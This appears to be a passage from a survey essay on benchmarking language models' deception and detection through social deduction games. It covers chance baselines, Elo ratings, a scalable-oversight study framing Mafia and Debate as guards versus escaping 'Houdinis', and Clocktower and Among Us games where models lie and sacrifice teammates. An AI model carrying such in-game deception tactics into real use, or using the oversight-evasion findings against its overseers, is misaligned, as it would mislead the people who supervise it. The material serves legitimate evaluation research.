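Eve in Decrypto puts clues together over several turns, as a villager does in Mafia. But she already knows which side Alice is on, so a clumsy hint can give away a code but can't make Alice look guilty. Alice also wants Eve to misunderstand her, whereas a debater wants the judge to understand. Bob is more like the judge because Alice wants him to understand her, but he knows the keywords, so she doesn't have to supply any missing evidence.

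The tailor and the surgeon can't speak, so their game leaves out the choice of evidence and words that makes up most of a debate. They also have identical interests, so neither could gain by misleading the other, and neither has any reason to doubt what the prompt says about their partner.

Ackerman's game comes closest to Mafia because it includes opponents and allows lies. Models that reasoned first sometimes gave up half a point to give an opponent a false answer. But when it was unclear whether the opponent would believe a lie, Ackerman accepted every defensible choice, so the score doesn't show whether the model expected to arouse suspicion. A player's knowledge in this game also depends only on whether they saw an event, while a judge in Debate may be 55% convinced by a speech and need one more passage.

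A good test for Mafia would check whether Ann accuses Ben less readily when Fay is likely to be a detective who has already cleared him. Among the listeners in these four games, only the human targets in MindGames form an opinion of the speaker's motives.

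## What win rates and ratings measure

In most studies of Mafia and similar games, researchers count wins over many games played by models instead of comparing two listeners in this way. A win rate reflects everything a player does, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how often a player with no insight into the other players would win.

### What a village wins by chance

An example game has five villagers, one mafioso and no special roles. It starts at night, and each day the village votes out one player at random.

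1. On the first night the mafioso kills a villager, so four villagers and the mafioso remain.
2. The first vote hits the mafioso with probability 1/5, and the village wins.
3. Otherwise, with probability 4/5, the village loses one of its own. The mafioso kills another villager that night, so two villagers and the mafioso remain.
4. The second vote hits the mafioso with probability 1/3. If it misses, only one villager and the mafioso remain, and the mafia wins because it equals the villagers in number.

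The village's chance of winning is therefore

$$\frac{1}{5}+\frac{4}{5}\cdot\frac{1}{3}=\frac{7}{15}\approx 47\%$$

A village that learns nothing from the conversation wins almost half its games. If a team of models wins 30 of 50 games, its 60% win rate is less than two standard errors above chance.

Adding a sixth villager lowers the village's chance to 37.5%. The village still gets two votes, but it must find the mafioso among six players and then four, instead of five and then three. A seventh villager gives it a third vote and raises its chance to 54%. In *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, Migdał (2010) found the same alternation between odd and even numbers under a slightly different rule, in which the last two players toss a coin.

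In large groups, the size of the mafia matters more than whether the total number of players is odd or even. Braverman and colleagues estimated from simulations that the two sides have equal chances when the number of mafiosi is about 0.64 times the square root of the number of players. A group four times as large needs twice as many mafiosi to keep the chances equal. They also conjectured that with two nights for every day, the cube root would replace the square root. *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* found that their main theorem didn't hold under its stated conditions, but confirmed their conclusion and proved the conjecture.

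The 47% is both a baseline for bad players and the village's win rate when both sides play ideally. A village that wins more often than this over many games has therefore benefited from the mafiosi's mistakes, and one that wins less often has let the mafiosi mislead it.

### From wins to ratings

A win rate also depends on the opponents. Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, allow for this. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's chance of winning is

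$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A player's predicted chance of winning is 50% against an opponent with an equal rating, 64% with a lead of 100 points, 76% with a lead of 200 and 91% with a lead of 400. Researchers usually fit all the ratings at once, choosing the values whose predicted chances best match the results.

Only differences between ratings on the same list are meaningful, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged. GPT-5 scored 1,492 in a 2025 Werewolf tournament reported by The Decoder, and Kimi K2.6 scored 1,747 in spring 2026 on Clocktower Radio, a site that ranks models at Blood on the Clocktower. These ratings come from different lists, so they don't show which model is the better player.

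In Mafia, a model can have separate ratings as a villager and as a mafioso. The difference between a villager rating and a mafioso rating reflects any advantage the rules give one side, as well as skill. If everyone in the six-player game above voted at random, the formula would still put the mafioso 23 points ahead of the villagers.

A single rating for both roles can hide a difference in skills. On Clocktower Radio, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro had almost the same rating, 1,747 and 1,743. Kimi won 76% of its games on the good side and 74% on the evil side, while MiMo won 88% and 58%. Kimi had played only 34 matches and MiMo 26, and their ratings had margins of error of about 100 points, so some of this difference may be luck.

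Team games also make it easy to count the same result several times. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) describes a system that saves money by scheduling more matches only between models whose order is still uncertain. In its two team games, it recorded each match four times, which exaggerated the savings for those games. In a rating, such repeated counting would make the margin of error look smaller than it is.

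### Mafia and Debate on the same scale

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) used Elo ratings to test whether generally better models are also better at catching others and at avoiding being caught. Each model got two ratings for each game, one as a Guard, who tries to keep control, and one as a Houdini, who tries to escape it. In Mafia, the five villagers were the Guards and the mafioso was the Houdini. In Debate, the judge was the Guard and the debaters were the Houdinis, who won when the judge chose the wrong answer.

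The researchers measured each model's general ability by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The 14 models, all now old, ranged from Llama 3.2 3B, at 1,103 points, to ChatGPT-4o, at 1,377.

In Mafia, the mafioso's and the villagers' ratings both rose roughly in a straight line with general ability. The villagers' line was steeper, so the same gain in general ability improved detection more than deception. This may be partly because one model played all five villagers, so a better model gave the village several better speakers, who may also have been less likely to attract suspicion. The villagers' rating combines these effects with their skill at finding the mafioso.

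In Debate, judges improved with general ability, but debaters' ratings stayed flat. Engels and colleagues expected this because the two debaters in a match are equally capable and argue for opposite answers. Better arguments for the right answer and for the wrong one can cancel out. The flat ratings could therefore mean that stronger debaters model the judge no better than weaker ones do, or that both sides do it much better.

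To tell these apart, researchers would have to match a strong debater against a weak one, as Khan and colleagues did in 2024. They found that judges were more accurate with more persuasive debaters, a gain that would lower the debaters' ratings on this scale.

The judges' improvement could also have several explanations. The main result comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions with popular but false answers, and a stronger judge may simply know the right ones. Prior knowledge is less likely to explain the similar trend on QuALITY, where the judge couldn't read the story. But a judge can still find the right answer by checking arguments against quotations, without thinking about the debaters' aims. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, neither judges nor debaters improved much. Each set supplied only 20 questions.

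Engels and colleagues also extended the fitted lines to a case where the overseen model's general rating is 400 points above the overseer's. The weaker model could oversee the stronger one directly or through a chain of intermediate models, in which every link had to succeed. Under the best arrangement, they estimated a success rate of 51.7% for Debate, close to the 50% a judge would get by guessing, and 13.5% for Mafia.

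The 13.5% figure for Mafia is far below chance, so the villagers would do better to ignore the conversation and vote at random. The researchers write that random players almost never win any of their games except Debate, but random voting would win the villagers about 47% of their Mafia games, provided that ties still led to someone's elimination. The 13.5% figure also depends on the lines continuing well beyond the data, since the strongest and weakest models in the experiment were only 274 points apart.

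### Three abilities in a four-player game

It is hard to tell who was responsible for a win in a game with five villagers and several days of talk. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reduces the game to a single decision in a version called Mini-Mafia, which has one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. On the first night, the mafioso always kills a villager and the detective always investigates the mafioso. The three survivors speak twice each, in random order and in at most 200 characters, and then vote secretly. The town wins if it votes out the mafioso and loses otherwise.

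This is close to a very short debate. The detective knows the truth, the mafioso has to defend a lie, and the villager, who has seen nothing, usually has the deciding vote. The game separates three abilities: the mafioso's deception, m, the detective's disclosure, d, and the villager's detection, v. Costa and Vicente assume that they determine the mafia's chance of winning, p, as follows:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=v\,(m-d)$$

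If the detective is one unit better than the mafioso, a villager with v = 1 lets the mafioso win 27% of the time, and one with v = 2 only 12%. A villager with v = 0 chooses each of them half the time, however well they argue. If every villager had the same v, this would be the Elo formula on a different scale. The term v is added because a better argument helps little if the judge can't recognize it.

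Ten models played 14,000 games in 140 combinations. Costa and Vicente tested the formula by fitting it to some of the combinations and predicting the results of the rest. The formula's average squared error was 0.0073, compared with 0.0312 for always predicting 50%, a reduction of 77%. But the mafia won only 35% of all games. Always predicting 35% would therefore have given an error of about 0.010, so most of the reduction comes from matching the average win rate rather than from predicting differences between models.

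Individual models still differed widely, and larger models did not always do better. As villagers, Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 50.6% of the time, which was no better than chance and worse than two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. GPT-5 Mini was the best detective. It revealed what it knew in the first round in 99.8% of games, whereas Llama 3.1 8B did not reveal it at all in 69.9% of its games.

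A detective that announces its result at once may understand that the villager lacks the decisive fact, or it may be following the rule "always announce your result", which is the best policy here because there is only one vote. In ordinary Mafia, the same announcement invites the mafia to kill the detective the next night, so a good detective sometimes has to wait.

One game suggests that Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned as if it were playing the ordinary version. Diana, the detective, announced that Bob was the mafioso. Claude, playing the villager Alice, objected that a real detective would take a huge risk by coming forward so early. But with three players left, a correct vote would end the game before another night. Alice then said she was inclined to believe Diana but voted against her.

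Costa and Vicente also measured the effects of two factors unrelated to ability, a player's name and speaking order. Players called Bob won 2.2 percentage points more often than players called Diana. Speaking last had a larger effect, raising the mafioso's win rate from 35.4% to 41.5% and the detective's from 64.6% to 71.7%. These increases are equivalent to about 44 Elo points for a mafioso and 57 for a detective. Assigning names and speaking orders at random evens out these advantages over many games, but in a short tournament they could decide which of two similar models comes first.

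All these models date from 2025 or earlier and played with one standard prompt, so the ranking is of little use now. But the results still show that a model can be good in one role and poor in another, which an overall win rate would hide.

### Early Werewolf tournaments

In *Werewolf Arena*, Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen (2024) had language models play Werewolf against each other in groups of eight, with two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and four ordinary villagers. Players bid from 0 to 4 for the next turn, so a model also had to judge when to speak. Each pair of models played ten games. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat GPT-4 in the final, especially when it played the villagers. GPT-4's werewolves spoke almost twice as often as Gemini's, and their long, indirect speeches seem to have made them look guilty.

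This tournament is old, but its simulations illustrate why a chance rate is valid only for the exact rules that produced it. Simulated villagers who exchanged no information won 1.2% of games. By the method used above, villagers would win about 23% of games if one random player were exiled every day, even without a seer or a doctor. The rules of *Werewolf Arena* require a majority to exile a player, and players who vote independently at random rarely produce one, which probably explains most of the gap. When the simulated seer announced every werewolf it found and everyone believed it, the villagers won every game.

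The researchers considered the game balanced because, with one exception, each model won 40–60% of its games in either role when playing against itself. Each model played only five such games, so 40–60% means two or three wins.

Foaster extended the design in the 2025 tournament that GPT-5 won. It added a mayoral election, which gives players some evidence before the first night, and rated each model separately as werewolf and as villager. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) also lists Werewolf among the games on its platform for contests between models.

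### Clocktower Bench

*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes a more recent tournament that uses a harder game, Blood on the Clocktower. Patel spent about $20,000 on 386 games. In each game, copies of one model made up the good team and copies of another made up the evil team. The leading evil player, the Demon, kills someone each night, and the good team has to execute the Demon to win.

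GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, came first. It rated about 430 points above Claude Opus 4.6, from February, which under the Elo formula means winning 92% of the games between them. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models gained 580 points between GPT-5.4 in March and Astra in September, equivalent to a 97% win rate against the older model.

Such large gains in a few months make it hard to argue that language models are simply bad at these games. Patel attributes the gains to better coordination, strategic reasoning and coherence over long games. The rating can't show how much each contributed, or whether the models understand other players better. Blanco adds that OpenAI's models lead Anthropic's because they play the good role better, being more skeptical of isolated evidence, and that the two companies' models are almost equally good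 at lying. Astra's first place therefore doesn't show that it deceives much better than its rivals.

Individual games show more of what the players had to work out. In one game, copies of Astra played the evil team against copies of Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon, Harper, pretended to be the Investigator, a good character who gets information about who may be evil. Harper's teammate Alex was the Baron, whose power doesn't depend on staying alive. In a private message, Alex suggested that Harper accuse him: "I'm expendable, especially if an Undertaker can see Baron and bolster Harper."

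Harper made the accusation and the village executed Alex. The Undertaker, a good character who learns the identity of executed players, then announced that Alex had been the Baron and concluded that Harper's information was real. Harper became the most trusted player and killed one good player after another until the evil team won.

The plan depended on several people's beliefs:

| Who | What they had to believe | True? |
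|---|---|---|
| The village | Alex is evil | Yes |
| The Undertaker | The executed player was the Baron | Yes |
| The village | Harper knew this from being the Investigator | No |
| The village | A Demon wouldn't give up a teammate | No |
| Alex and Harper | The village will take the Undertaker's report as proof of Harper's honesty | Yes |

The last belief is second-order, and the fourth is what makes the trick work. Suppose the villagers' suspicion of Harper is 0.3 before the accusation. They think a good player in Harper's position would expose a real enemy half the time, but a Demon only 5% of the time. After the Undertaker's report, Bayes' rule lowers their suspicion to

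$$\frac{0.3\times 0.05}{0.3\times 0.05+0.7\times 0.5}\approx 0.04$$

If the villagers had expected a Demon to do this as often as a good player, their suspicion would have stayed at 0.3 and Alex's death would have achieved little. The plan had to account for what the village thought Demons were willing to do.

Alex's message is better evidence than the win, because in it Alex names the player whose knowledge mattered and predicts how that knowledge would affect Harper's reputation. But sacrificing a partner is a familiar tactic in these games, and Foaster found that a version of Kimi K2 did it frequently in Werewolf. Astra may have known the tactic from written advice and used it where it fit. A stricter test would be to repeat the game without an Undertaker among the possible characters and see whether Alex still volunteers. Patel also picked this game as an impressive example, so it shows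 that Astra can play this way but not how often it does.

Another of Patel's examples depends on how players would interpret an event that hadn't happened yet. Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team against Opus 4.6, and the village was about to execute the real Demon, Jules. If Jules died, an evil teammate could become the new Demon, and the game would continue without the village knowing why. One good player, Harper, was the Saint, and if the village executed Harper, the evil team would win immediately.

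The teammate joined the attack on Jules and proposed that if the game continued after the execution, the village should execute Harper next. To the good players, a game that continued would suggest that Jules had been innocent and that Harper had lied about being the Saint. The Saint called this a fair deal. The teammate knew of another reason the game might continue, and she was counting on the others to overlook it.

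### Teams of copies

Alex and Harper were copies of the same model. A player can often predict what such a teammate will do by asking what it would do itself in the teammate's place, without needing a description of the teammate's habits or way of thinking.

The same method can work across teams when one model plays every role. Engels and colleagues print part of a Mafia game in which Gemini 2.0 Flash played everyone. Emma, a villager, imagined being the mafioso and being accused of being too quiet. She concluded that she would try to look cooperative, and that she was already doing so. She then asked Mary what she would do differently. Mary, who was the mafioso, replied that any answer might make her look more suspicious.

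Emma's reasoning fits the definition of theory of mind, because she attributed aims to a mafioso and tried to use them, as people do when they predict one another. But the mafioso was a copy of Emma, so her guess doesn't show how well she would predict someone who plays differently. Performance can be much worse with a different partner. The simple Decrypto program did very well with its own copy but won no games with a human Alice.

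In Patel's games the opposing team runs on a different model, so a player who predicts its opponents by asking what it would do itself is more likely to be wrong. The scheme with the Baron also relied less on silent agreement because Alex explained it in words that a different model could have followed. Even so, the ratings measure how well a model works with itself, so they don't show how well Astra would do with a human partner or a copy of Claude.

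Similarity can also be a disadvantage. Foaster found that Grok 4's two werewolves tended to attack together and give identical reasons, which careful villagers noticed. In one game, a villager pointed out that whenever one of the pair was suspected, the other immediately defended it.

*Werewolf Arena* reported that GPT-4 and Gemini both seemed able to recognize the other team by its style. If one model plays all the good players and another plays all the evil ones, a good player could find the evil team by looking for speakers whose style differs from its own. It could then win without inferring what the speakers know or want, but this method would stop working if both teams contained both models.

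Mini-Mafia has a related problem: in each of the 140 combinations tested, one model played at least two of the three roles. A villager might trust a detective partly because the same model plays both and they reason alike. Costa and Vicente's formula remains untested on games among three different models, which make up 720 of the 1,000 possible combinations.

Tournaments can reduce this problem by drawing the players at random from several models, as the MultiMind experiments did, and estimating how much each model adds to its team's chance of winning. A more specific test would keep Astra as the Demon but replace Alex with a different model, then with a person. If Astra's win rate fell sharply even when the replacement played as well as Alex in other games, much of its coordination would have depended on playing with a copy of itself.

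## Asking players whom they suspect

Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, argues for belief elicitation, which means asking players during the game what they believe, separately from what they say in public. To support this, Mirakhor contrasts two impostors who have the same win rate for very different reasons. One talks the crew out of voting at every meeting, while the other kills twice in the first three turns and never speaks again.

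Mirakhor's Carnegie Mellon thesis applies the method to AmongUs-X, a text version of Among Us. It covers 8,718 games and 21 models, the latest being GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from early 2026. In 1,920 games, copies of one model played every role (self-play). In the other 6,798, one model played the crew and a different one played the impostors (cross-play).

### Questions before and after each meeting

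Each game has four or five crewmates and one or two impostors. The crew wins by finishing its chores or voting out every impostor. The impostors win by killing until they equal the crew in number, or by surviving until time runs out. When someone reports a body or presses the emergency button, the players hold a meeting:

1. Before anyone speaks, each living player privately gives the probability that each of the others is an impostor, and says how likely they are to vote for each player or for nobody.
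2. The players speak in three rounds, one for testimony, one for cross-examination and one for final arguments.
3. Each player privately answers the same questions again.
4. Everyone votes at once.

Any change between the two sets of answers comes from the meeting, since the players see nothing new on the map in between.

A model may state a number that doesn't match what it would otherwise predict, especially if it is an impostor keeping up a pretence. For the 11 open-weight models, Mirakhor therefore also used token probabilities. The program asks "Is Ann the Impostor?" and reads off how probable the model makes "Yes" and "No" as its next word. The suspicion is then

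$$b=\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

If "Yes" has probability 0.3 and "No" 0.5, the suspicion is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375. The companies behind the closed models don't release these numbers, so the main results use stated probabilities.

Stated probabilities and token probabilities agreed only loosely, with a correlation of 0.34 across 78,838 pairs of answers. The stated probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, while more of the token probabilities fell in between.

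### Scores for detection and deception

AmongUs-X measures detection by the mean squared error of a player's suspicions. Let $b_i(j)$ be player i's suspicion of player j, and let $y_j$ be 1 if j is an impostor and 0 otherwise. With n players, the error is

$$C_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\bigl(b_i(j)-y_j\bigr)^2$$

and the detection score is $1-C_i$, so a perfect detector scores 1.

Suppose Ann is the only impostor among five players, and someone calls a meeting before she has killed anyone. After the discussion, Fay's suspicions are 0.6 for Ann, 0.2 for Ben, and 0.1 each for Cora and Dan. The squared errors are 0.16, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, and their average is 0.055, so Fay's detection score is 0.945.

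The score for deception, which Mirakhor calls deceptive efficacy, is the average fall in the crewmates' suspicion of an impostor i during a meeting:

$$\Delta S_i=\frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{j\in O_i}\bigl(b_j^{\text{before}}(i)-b_j^{\text{after}}(i)\bigr)$$

Here $O_i$ is the set of living crewmates who answered both times. Suppose all four crewmates suspected Ann at 0.25 before the meeting, and afterwards Ben is at 0.45, Cora at 0.25, Dan at 0.10 and Fay at 0.60. Their average rises to 0.35, so Ann's deceptive efficacy is −0.10. But she has made Dan less suspicious, and in a close vote she may need his support.

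The other six measures are:

- social influence, or how far the other players' voting intentions move;
- belief volatility, or how much a listener's suspicions change;
- consensus, or how far a team agrees on whom to vote out;
- alibi grounding, or how well the rooms a player claims to have visited match the rooms they did visit;
- coordination between teammates who haven't agreed on a plan, based on where they go and whether their stories match;
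- objective viability, which combines survival with tasks done or crewmates killed.

The measure of a player's social influence compares everyone else's voting intentions before and after the whole meeting. A player who said nothing would therefore score nearly the same as the one who changed everybody's mind.

### Ratings that follow detection but not deception

In self-play, every model's average deceptive efficacy was negative, ranging from −0.167 for Gemma 4 31B to −0.005 for a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, though the latter was indistinguishable from zero. This means that, on average, crewmates left a meeting more suspicious of the real impostor than when it began. Larger open-weight models generally detected impostors better than smaller ones, but their deceptive efficacy was no better.

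For cross-play, Mirakhor compared these measures with ratings based on wins. The simplest rating, the logarithm of the odds of winning in a given role, ignores opponents' strength. Two standard methods, Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill, account for it. The table gives the correlations across 20 models.

| Rating and measure | Win odds | Bradley–Terry | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew rating and detection | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
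| Impostor rating and deceptive efficacy | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Impostor rating and objective viability | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Mirakhor concludes that impostors win by killing and surviving rather than by changing beliefs, and that no rating based only on wins can measure deception. The correlation of 0.22 is too low for the impostor ratings to be a good measure of deceptive efficacy, but the broader conclusion is less secure. The contrast with detection shrinks when the ratings allow for opponents, and 20 models are few for comparing correlations of 0.44 and 0.19. Objective viability is also partly a count of kills, and killing is the main way for an impostor to win, so some correlation with wins is built in.

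The separate results for the four set-ups are also less one-sided. With one impostor, the win-odds rating correlated slightly more with deceptive efficacy (0.36 and 0.48) than with objective viability (0.35 and 0.40). With two impostors, it correlated more with objective viability. In self-play, impostors' win rates correlated at 0.65 with deceptive efficacy, although a caption in the thesis calls the relationship "essentially flat".

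Self-play also makes it hard to compare how well models deceive, because a model that is good at finding impostors has to deceive equally skilled copies of itself. Across the 21 models, detection and deceptive efficacy had a correlation of −0.75. The small DeepSeek model had the deceptive efficacy closest to zero, but it played against one of the crews weakest at detection. Gemma 4 31B looked like the worst deceiver, but it faced one of the crews best at detection. To compare the two as deceivers, researchers would need to test both against the same crew.

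Newer models may also deceive better, as GPT-6 Astra's scheme with the Baron in Clocktower Bench suggests.

### Is detection solved?

Mirakhor reads the self-play results as showing that "detection is solved but deception is not". The detection scores of the 21 models ranged from 0.761 to 0.857 out of a maximum of 1, but a player who pays no attention to the game also scores well.

In the five-player game, a crewmate sees four others, one of whom is an impostor. If the crewmate always states 0.25 for each of them, the squared error is $0.75^2=0.5625$ for the impostor and $0.25^2=0.0625$ for each of the three innocent players. The average is 0.1875, so the detection score is 0.8125. In general, if a share q of the others are impostors, always stating q gives an average squared error of $q(1-q)$.

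Once the impostor has killed one crewmate, each survivor sees three other players instead of four, so the constant answer becomes one third. The table compares the models' average score with that of this strategy at the start of a game and after one crewmate has died.

| Set-up | Constant answer at the start | Constant answer after one death | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 crewmates, 1 impostor | 0.813 | 0.778 | 0.871 |
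| 5 crewmates, 1 impostor | 0.840 | 0.813 | 0.883 |
| 4 crewmates, 2 impostors | 0.760 | 0.750 | 0.749 |
| 5 crewmates, 2 impostors | 0.778 | 0.760 | 0.776 |

With one impostor, the models clearly did better than the constant answer, but they removed only about 30% of its error as calculated at the start. With two impostors, they did about as well as simply counting the players. Voting out an impostor lowers the share of impostors, so the exact comparison depends on who was alive at each meeting. In the two-impostor games of the open-weight models, 37% and 32% of the judged players were impostors. Always answering with those shares would have scored 0.767 and 0.782, slightly more than the models' averages.

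A model that scores near the constant answer may still have learned something, however, because squared error heavily penalizes overconfidence. Suppose a crewmate in the five-player game always states 1 for one suspect and 0 for the other three. A correct choice gives an error of 0 and a wrong one an error of 0.5. If the crewmate picks the real impostor 60% of the time, the detection score is 0.80, below the score for always stating 0.25. Yet a crew whose members are right 60% of the time will vote out the impostor far more often than one that guesses at random.

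This probably explains part of the results, since the models' stated suspicions clustered near 0 and 1. Crews won 93.5% and 92.3% of the self-play games with one impostor, so they evidently voted and did their chores well enough. With two impostors, they won 45.6% and 65.2%. It would help to report, alongside the detection score, how often a crewmate's top suspect is an impostor, compared with how often a random choice would be.

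### Why calibration says little about insight

A player is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match the actual frequencies, so about 70% of the players it gives a suspicion of 0.7 should turn out to be impostors. Mirakhor sorted the suspicions into 15 bands and averaged the gap between probability and actual frequency, giving more weight to bands with more answers. The average gap in cross-play was only 0.009 for stated probabilities and 0.012 for token probabilities. Mirakhor takes this as evidence that the models report their beliefs faithfully.

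A player can be well calibrated while knowing very little about who is guilty. In the five-player game, the crewmate who always states 0.25 is perfectly calibrated at the start, because exactly one of the other four players is an impostor, even though this crewmate can't tell Ann from Ben.

The cross-play figures are weaker still because the data include too few impostors. Only 2–6% of the players judged were impostors, depending on the model that played the crew. The share should be at least 20%, because at least one in five of a crewmate's fellow players is always an impostor. The cross-play data contain about 620 judgements per game, compared with 60 for the open-weight models in self-play. The number of judgements about actual impostors is similar, at roughly 15 and 17 per game, so almost all the extra judgements must be about players recorded as innocent. With so few impostors, someone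 who always answered 0 would have an average gap of about 0.02 for most of the crew models.

In self-play, where the shares are realistic, the average gap was 0.106 for stated probabilities and 0.273 for token probabilities. Mirakhor attributes the larger errors for individual models to smaller samples. That explanation doesn't fit well, because the three models with the most judgements had the largest errors in stated probabilities (0.156 to 0.182), while GPT-5.4 Mini, with about a third as many, had the smallest (0.017).

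Poorly calibrated answers can still be useful, because a constant exaggeration cancels out in deceptive efficacy, as it would if we compared an overconfident debater's predictions about two judges. But we can't tell from the cross-play figures whether a stated 0.7 can be taken at face value.

### Suspicion may rise even when a lie works

Deceptive efficacy reflects everything that happened during a meeting, so it doesn't isolate the effect of what the impostor said. Suppose Ann is the impostor. If Ben reports seeing her near the body and Cora works out that her route was impossible, suspicion of Ann could rise a great deal even if she gave the best possible defence.

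Suspicion of a guilty player should rise somewhat on average even without a witness. In the earlier Mafia example, Fay's suspicion of Ann rises from 0.25 to 0.35 if Ann accuses someone and falls to 0.17 if she stays silent. The average, weighted by how often a guilty Ann does each, is 0.28, so her deceptive efficacy is −0.03 even though she never contradicts herself or reveals anything by mistake.

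Any listener who knows how guilty and innocent players tend to behave will likewise become more suspicious of a guilty player on average, because the evidence more often points towards the truth than away from it. The average stays level only if the guilty player behaves exactly as an innocent one would. Over many games, an impostor can therefore average at most zero unless the listeners are mistaken about how impostors behave. The negative scores of all 21 models may be due as much to competent crewmates as to incompetent liars.

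To isolate the effect of a speech, an experimenter could copy the game at the start of a meeting and run the meeting twice, once with the impostor's speeches and once without them. The effect on suspicion would be

$$D=s_{\text{silent}}-s_{\text{speaking}}$$

where each s is the crewmates' average suspicion of the impostor at the end. Suppose suspicion of Ann starts at 0.25 and rises to 0.50 if she says nothing, but only to 0.35 if she gives an alibi. Her deceptive efficacy is −0.10, but her alibi lowered the final suspicion by 0.15. Because silence can itself look guilty, the experimenter should also try a neutral remark, such as "I have nothing to add."

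*Hoodwinked* (2023), an older experiment, included a rough comparison of this kind for the group as a whole. In its text game, players search a locked house for a key while one of them tries to kill the others. The players banished the killer in 55% of games with discussion and 33% of games without. With the models of that time, conversation evidently helped the innocent players more than it helped the killer. But the silent games removed everyone's speeches at once, so we can't tell from them whether the killer's own words helped or hurt the killer.

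### How much the software does for the liar

The harness in AmongUs-X, the software and prompts through which a model plays, gives players a lot of help. Mirakhor added this help because models in an earlier version described rooms they had never entered, repeated rumours as if they had witnessed the events, and sometimes confessed to murder. The thesis calls these additions controls because they are meant to keep such blunders from deciding the games.

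After a kill, the program picks a false alibi for the impostor: a room that isn't next to the kill and contains one of the impostor's pretended tasks. At the meeting, it reminds the impostor of this room and offers three possible lies: using a safe alibi, framing a particular crewmate, or claiming that the victim was still alive somewhere else shortly before the kill. Another check rejects a speech if, for example, it reveals where the murder happened, and the model then generates a new one.

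The program also helps the listeners. It stores what each player has seen separately from what others have said, and checks claims about rooms against its records of who was where. It then adds a note to the listener's prompt that marks a claim as a lie, confirms it, or gives no information. The program may therefore give the impostor a false alibi and then expose it to a listener. How often this can happen depends on whether the program checks claims against every player's movements or only what that listener could have seen, which the thesis doesn't make clear. If it uses every player's movements, much of the rise in suspicion could come from the notes.

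When the check on speeches was on, 54.6% of the impostors' statements contained a false alibi, compared with 17.8% when it was off. The check also reduced made-up claims by crewmates from 26.3% to 7.8% of their statements. The frequency of lying in AmongUs-X therefore depends partly on the harness.

Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of Among Us without such a menu. They gave copies of Llama 3.2 their roles, objectives and a list of possible actions, and the players wrote their own messages. The impostors rarely lied outright. When they deceived, they mostly hedged or gave vague answers that they could later deny. They did this more under social pressure, but it was not reliably linked to winning.

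The impostors in these games won more often than the crew overall, even though they lied so cautiously. Crews did better when their discussions led to an ejection, but the length and number of discussions made little difference. These results support Mirakhor's point that an impostor can win without much skill at deception. The example is narrow, however, because Llama 3.2 is an old and fairly weak model. Its 3-billion-parameter version was also the only model in AmongUs-X whose impostors won most of their self-play games.

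The harness still leaves the impostor to decide which lie to use, how to word it, and how to defend it under questioning, and these decisions can require theory of mind. Suppose the program offers Ann an alibi in the storage room. If she knows Fay was there at the time, she should choose something else, but the alibi may be fine if only Ben was there and he has since died. An experimenter could keep the menu the same, change which living crewmate had been in the storage room, and see whether Ann's choice changes. Counting false alibis would not reveal this, since Ann lies either way.

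### Labels for beliefs about beliefs

AmongUs-X asks only for first-order beliefs, such as how likely Ann is to be an impostor. It doesn't ask Ann how strongly she thinks Fay suspects her. The experimenter could easily add this question and, as in the proposed test for debaters, check Ann's answer against Fay's actual suspicion, which the program already records.

The Avalon collection by Saad and colleagues does include second-order beliefs. It has 1,000 reasoning records, each made from the point of view of a good player called the Investigator after one round. For every other player, the record contains:

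- an explanation of their conduct on the assumption that they are good, and another on the assumption that they are evil;
- a level of suspicion, from minimal to extreme;
- a statement of what the player believes;
- for strongly suspected players only, a statement of what the player wants the Investigator to believe, and why.

In one sample, a quest by two players fails. A good player accuses an evil one, who deflects. Another good player is unsure, and the second evil player claims to be well suited to lead the next quest. The Investigator strongly suspects the player who deflected and infers that this player expects the confusion to delay an accusation. This inference connects what the suspect said to its intended effect on the listeners, which a detector trained only on the labels "good" and "evil" wouldn't have to do.

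Language models wrote most of the dialogue. The program gave each speaker a role, a level of skill and one of 37 tactics, such as telling half-truths or reversing an accusation. GPT-5.4 then wrote two versions of the Investigator's reasoning without seeing the secret roles, and another model, the judge, chose one. Two people who also didn't know the roles checked these choices. Their agreement with each other and with the judge was between 0.92 and 0.94, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

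By the end of the game, the selected records named both evil players in 93.2% of games. Choosing two of the other four players at random would identify both in one game out of six. Some of the accuracy may come from the quest results, which GRAIL and CSP4SDG also used.

Neither result confirms the second-order labels. When the Investigator writes that a suspect expects confusion to delay an accusation, there is no separate record of the suspect's expectations to check this against. The human checkers could judge whether the inference was plausible, and the secret roles could confirm that the suspect was evil. But an evil player might have deflected for another reason, or because the program had assigned deflection as that round's tactic.

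The collection has second-order labels only for strongly suspected players, so it has none for a successful deceiver, who attracts little suspicion. It also has none for a good player who realizes that others suspect them and tries to clear their name. A detector trained on these labels may learn to explain the motives only of players it already rates as suspicious.

Training on the collection did help with games from outside it. In 20 Avalon games played by people, every trained version identified the evil players better than the original model did. The trained versions are therefore less likely to have learned only the habits of the program that generated the training games. The result doesn't show that they needed the nested beliefs, because the training records also contained first-order suspicions and explanations of the quest results.

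### An outside reader and a human baseline

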